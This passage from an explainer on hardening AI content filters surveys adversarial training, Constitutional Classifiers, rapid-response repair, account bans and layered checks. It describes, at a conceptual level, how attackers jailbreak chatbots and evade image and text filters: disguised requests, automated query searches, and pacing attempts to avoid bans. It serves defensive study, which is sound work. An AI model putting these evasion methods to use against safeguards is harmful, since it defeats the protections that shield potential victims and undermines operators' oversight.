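where *s* is the model's score, *x* is a text, *x*′ is its manipulated version and *w* sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty applies when a manipulation raises the score, because a spammer wants an irrelevant page to rank higher. Someone evading a moderation classifier wants a lower score, so there the difference would have to run the other way, *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′). If an advertisement scores 0.9 and its disguised version scores 0.5, the penalty is 0.16*w*, and training pulls the two scores together.

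Training against one kind of manipulation often gave little protection against another. For instance, models trained to withstand swapped words could still be vulnerable to inserted sentences. Training on paraphrases improved resistance so little that Tamber and colleagues left it out of their combined method. That is discouraging for operators, whose users evade filters by rewording, although those paraphrases were generated by a language model and weren't designed to fool another model.

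Combining several kinds of manipulation in training worked better than using any one, and it also made the models better at their ordinary task. The older version of adversarial training in the table above lowered attack success by only about one percentage point and reduced accuracy on film reviews by four points. Adversarial training takes more compute but doesn't make the classifier slower to use. It can protect much less when the attacker can make more queries, as the experiment with search models showed.

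### Classifiers trained on written rules

A filter's operator can also write a list of rules about what is forbidden and have a language model produce training examples from it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, calls its version of this method Constitutional Classifiers, after the list, which it calls a constitution. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied the method to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

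The rules describe forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, they forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals but permit explaining high-school chemistry. A language model writes questions and answers for every subject on the list. Other programs then translate and paraphrase these texts and disguise them with known attack methods, so the method includes a good deal of adversarial training. One classifier learns to check what the user sends. Another checks the reply as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway through. If the policy changes, the developer edits the rules and generates new examples.

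Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a subject. An automated judge compared the answers to ten target questions with those a chatbot without safeguards would give. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of the chatbot without safeguards.

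The prototype was far too strict to use, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with more examples of harmless text and tested them on 5,681 automated attacks that used disguises absent from the training. The classifiers cut the success rate of such attacks from 86% to below 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run the chatbot rose by 23.7%. Wrongful refusals increased more for questions about chemistry, so people with a legitimate interest in the subject were affected most.

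People soon adapted to the new classifiers, though the automated attacks couldn't. In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded chatbot online for a week and challenged the public to make it answer eight questions. The company reported that four of the 339 participants succeeded on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers had got past the earlier design by disguising the request or the reply so that neither looked harmful when a classifier read it alone. The new system therefore reads the reply together with the request.

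Such disguises can also make the chatbot's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions when they were asked plainly, but only 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get wrong advice, much as the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game loses sales with each change to the wording.

Reading everything together took more computation, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter check that runs first. In the final version, this check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the chatbot already computes while writing. It sends about 5.5% of conversations to the full classifier. The table compares the four versions. A "serious hole" is an attack that got the chatbot to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded chatbot would give.

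| Version | Serious holes | Attackers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing, relative to the earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Request and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| With a small classifier in front | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| With a probe in front | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The most impressive result is the reduction in computing. The earlier design, in 2025, added about a quarter to the computing needed to run a chatbot, while the latest one adds less than 1%.

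Cunningham and colleagues compare the new wrongful refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. The final version also refuses more than the two intermediate ones.

The evidence on evasion is promising but limited. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious hole, after 30 hours of work, and nobody got all eight questions answered. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 3.7 serious holes, so even if the final version were no better, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The versions also guarded different chatbots, and the target questions and rewards changed.

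Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with a small classifier in front either, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. People had found four universal jailbreaks for the earlier design, each taking 27 hours on average.

These classifiers cover a narrow subject that few people ask about. A ban on sexual pictures or abuse applies to requests that are much more like ordinary ones, so the same method would probably block more legitimate requests there.

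### Repairing a filter from one example

If some evasions will always succeed, an operator can try to make each one short-lived. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from a single successful attack. They used six published methods of jailbreaking chatbots and gave the defender one example of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per method, and the researchers trained the filter on these and harmless prompts.

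Training on the imitations cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and that of variants the defender hadn't seen by 93.6%. These figures are averages over three chatbots, and another model judged whether each reply was harmful. Each set of test attacks covered 100 forbidden requests.

Most of the improvement came from the imitations. When the filter learned from the six examples alone, 12% of all the test attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it also learned from the imitations. Peng and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, in which a language model wrote patterns for blocking particular strings of text, much like an automatic keyword list. It worked well against the same attacks but much less well against variants, which fits what happened when companies blocked a particular prompt on their image services.

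Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. That result may make the method look better than it is, because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection of chatbot conversations. The test also used fixed sets of attacks, so nobody tried to work around the repaired filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the repairs work may find ways to exploit them. Newer chatbots have since replaced the ones tested, such as GPT-4o.

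The method starts only after the operator notices an attack, so it depends on monitoring, user reports or rewards for reporting weaknesses. Regular retraining, which worked well in Piet and colleagues' simulated traffic, needs less investigation but depends on the filter already detecting most new attacks.

### How quickly does a repair have to come?

The answer depends on how long it takes a successful attacker to do harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works this out for an imaginary chatbot developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The developer pays for reports of jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets, and retrains its classifiers and chatbot on new ones every 24 hours. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards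 or restrict access.

The argument measures safeguards by the time they cost an attacker. Suppose that somebody planning a harmful project could get *Q* requests answered per day from an unguarded chatbot, and that *E*(*r*) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. If *P*₀(*t*) is the chance that the project succeeds after time *t* without safeguards, and *P*₁(*t*) is the chance with them, then

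*P*₁(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *P*₀(*r*/*Q*).

For example, a project that needs 40 answers at two a day takes 20 days on an unguarded chatbot. If evading the safeguards 40 times takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. Many people willing to spend 20 days on such a project would presumably give up before 80.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless overnight. The risk took three months to pass the limit because projects already under way needed time to finish, so a month was enough for the developer to react. That margin depends on invented inputs, and the researchers call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

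An image service rarely has such a margin, because a user may need only one successful request and a fake nude picture does harm as soon as somebody shares it. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests. Fixing the filter quickly still protects the people whom later users would have targeted by copying the same evasion.

### Telling the attacker less

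A filter that returns a score shows an attacker which small changes help, so an operator can slow the attacker by returning only a pass or a block. That would have hindered the seller trying to get past the toy spam filter and Hayase and colleagues' automated attack on OpenAI's moderation model, which relied on scores.

It is unclear how much hiding a classifier's scores helps against a capable attacker. Yu and colleagues found that attacks using only a classifier's labels could do better than attacks using its scores. The SneakyPrompt program needed fewer than ten queries on average to get past Stable Diffusion's built-in image check, although it was told only whether each attempt had passed. People who copy wording that has already worked for others don't need any feedback.

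Withholding the reason for a refusal also hurts honest users. A programmer who asked Imagen for a picture of John Smith got a numerical code and had to ask strangers what was wrong. An operator could give reasons only to users who have verified their identity, which would help most developers without helping anonymous attackers.

### Spotting a search in progress

Someone searching for a wording that passes the filter sends many similar queries, most of which are blocked. An operator can convert each query into a list of numbers, as a moderation classifier does, and compare it with the account's recent queries. Many close matches in a short time suggest a search. The SneakyPrompt program sent DALL-E 2 about 24 versions of each prompt on average, which would stand out if the service looked for bursts of similar queries.

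Many honest users also send long runs of similar queries. Someone who wants a watercolour of the Seattle skyline may try fifteen versions before the light looks right. Counting only runs with many blocked queries spares most of these people, but not those whom the filter blocks by mistake. Harmless queries far outnumber forbidden ones, so even a small rate of false alarms would mean that most alarms concern honest users. The operator must also store and compare what people write, which reduces their privacy.

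An attacker who knows about such monitoring can adapt to it, for instance by splitting the search across several accounts. Attackers can also develop prompts on public models without querying the target. In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) prepared prompts this way from 150 forbidden requests. They report average success rates across six test systems of 29.2% and 33.3%, according to two automated judges.

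### Banning accounts

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the service bans an account after five blocked attempts. The chance that all five fail is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so an attacker succeeds before the ban with 22.6% of accounts. The attacker therefore needs about 4.4 accounts per success on average.

With bans, a success still takes 20 attempts on average, but the attacker also has to replace the accounts that the service bans along the way, about 3.4 per success. This adds about seven minutes if a new account takes two minutes to open, and about a week if the service checks identity and a new account takes two days to arrange. That is why Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer combines bans with identity checks. To measure the effect, the developer lets one group of testers keep working after they would have been banned and asks another group how long it takes to replace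 an account. It then adds that time to the first group's results for every ban.

Bans hurt an attacker more when the filter is strong.

| Chance of success per attempt | Accounts that succeed before the fifth block | Accounts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.8% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 20.4 |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 40.4 |

The top row roughly describes someone who reuses a successful prompt against Stable Diffusion's image checks. A ban after five blocks hardly affects them.

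Many failed attempts don't count towards a ban because they end in a harmless picture instead of a block. In OpenAI's test of GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 21.9% of prompts led to a block and 1.09% to a forbidden picture, or about 20 blocks per forbidden picture. If accounts were banned after five blocks, an attacker would have lost about four accounts per forbidden picture. OpenAI wrote those prompts, so an attacker who adapted would probably lose fewer.

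A strict rule also catches honest users. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts, someone who sends 20 a day collects five blocks in 25 days on average. The operator can avoid this by counting only recent blocks, such as those from the last day. An honest user would then have about one chance in 750,000 of reaching five on any given day if wrongful blocks came at random, but they don't. A man named John Smith who keeps asking for his own portrait could reach five in a few minutes.

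Letting old blocks expire also helps patient attackers. An attacker who stops after four failures a day never triggers the ban and, with a 5% chance of success per attempt, succeeds after 5.4 days on average. The rule then only slows attackers down, which may still discourage someone who wanted a picture that evening.

### Adding a second layer

An image check after a text filter gives the operator a second chance to stop a forbidden picture. Suppose each lets through 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If half of the attacks that get past the text filter also get past the image check, 5% get past both.

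Checks tend to miss the same attacks because some disguises are hard for every check to catch. Suppose one disguise in ten is especially good, and each of two checks lets through 82% of those and 2% of the rest. Each check then lets through 10% of attacks overall, and 6.8% get through both, even if the checks err independently on any given disguise.

Attackers make this worse by keeping and sharing the disguises that beat both checks and dropping the rest, since they see only what gets through the whole system. If everyone in the example switches to the especially good disguises, 67% of attacks get through the same two checks, far more than the 1% that the operator calculated from their separate error rates.

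OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Images 2.0 show how often its two checks miss the same pictures on a fixed set of prompts, before attackers have adapted to the system. The prompt check missed 22.8% of the violating pictures and the image check missed 12.7%. If these errors had been independent, 2.9% of the violating pictures would have passed both checks, but 3.9% did. Errors overlapped much more among the older filters that Zhang and colleagues combined. If those errors had been independent, about 2% of risky prompts would have produced a forbidden picture, but 8.9% did, partly because each image check ignored whole subjects.

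Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's classifiers on text alone by replaying a tenth of the attackers' prompts against several versions of the system. With only the chatbot's own training as protection, about 14% succeeded. Adding a classifier that checks requests reduced that to 2%. Adding a second that checks replies stopped about three-quarters of the remaining attacks, which left 0.5%.

Layers of filtering work best when they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that their classifiers gave to about 7,000 past attacks. Two small classifiers of the same kind but different sizes tended to rank the attacks similarly. The rankings from the probe, which uses the chatbot's internal numbers instead of the text, matched theirs less closely. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores,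 and it used less computation.

Extra layers also block more harmless requests. If two checks each block 1% of harmless requests and err independently, together they block nearly 2%. To keep the total at 1%, the operator has to make each check more lenient, which loses part of the protection gained by adding a layer.

A filter can avoid this problem by using a check that needs little compute to decide which requests go to a second, more compute-intensive check. It then refuses a request only after the second check, which is more thorough. But an attack that fools the first check never reaches the second. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set their first classifier to flag nearly every known attack, which meant sending about a tenth of all traffic to the second check.

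### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Chance per attempt | Success on news articles fell from 81.8% to 27.0% | Slower checks, garbled names | New phrases in standard spelling |
| Adversarial training | Chance per attempt | From very little to a great deal, depending on method and budget | Computing for training | Kinds of disguise missing from the training |
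| Classifiers trained on rules | Chance per attempt | Success of automated attacks fell from 86% to under 5% | More refusals, 23.7% more computing in 2025 | Experts with time and automated tools |
| A second layer | Chance per attempt | Success fell from 2% to 0.5% | Computing, more wrongful blocks | Disguises that beat both layers |
| Less feedback | Number of attempts needed | No clean measurement | Unexplained refusals | Copied wordings |
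| Monitoring and bans | Number of attempts available | 4.4 accounts per success in the example | Privacy, bans on honest users | Copied wordings, rehearsed attacks |
| Repair from one example | Time an evasion stays open | Success of new variants fell by 93.6% | Monitoring and retraining | Whatever happens before the repair |

The effects come from different systems and attacks, so the table can't rank the remedies.

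When a user keeps rewording a request, lowering the chance that each attempt gets past the filter has nearly the same effect as limiting the number of attempts. With 20 attempts at 5% each, the user succeeds 64% of the time. Halving either the chance or the number of attempts reduces that to about 40%. But a stricter filter risks blocking anyone who writes about a sensitive subject, while a limit on blocked attempts affects only users whom the filter keeps stopping.

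Neither measure does much against users who copy wording from others, unless it happens to block that wording. The operator's best remedy is to fix the gap in the filter before the wording spreads.
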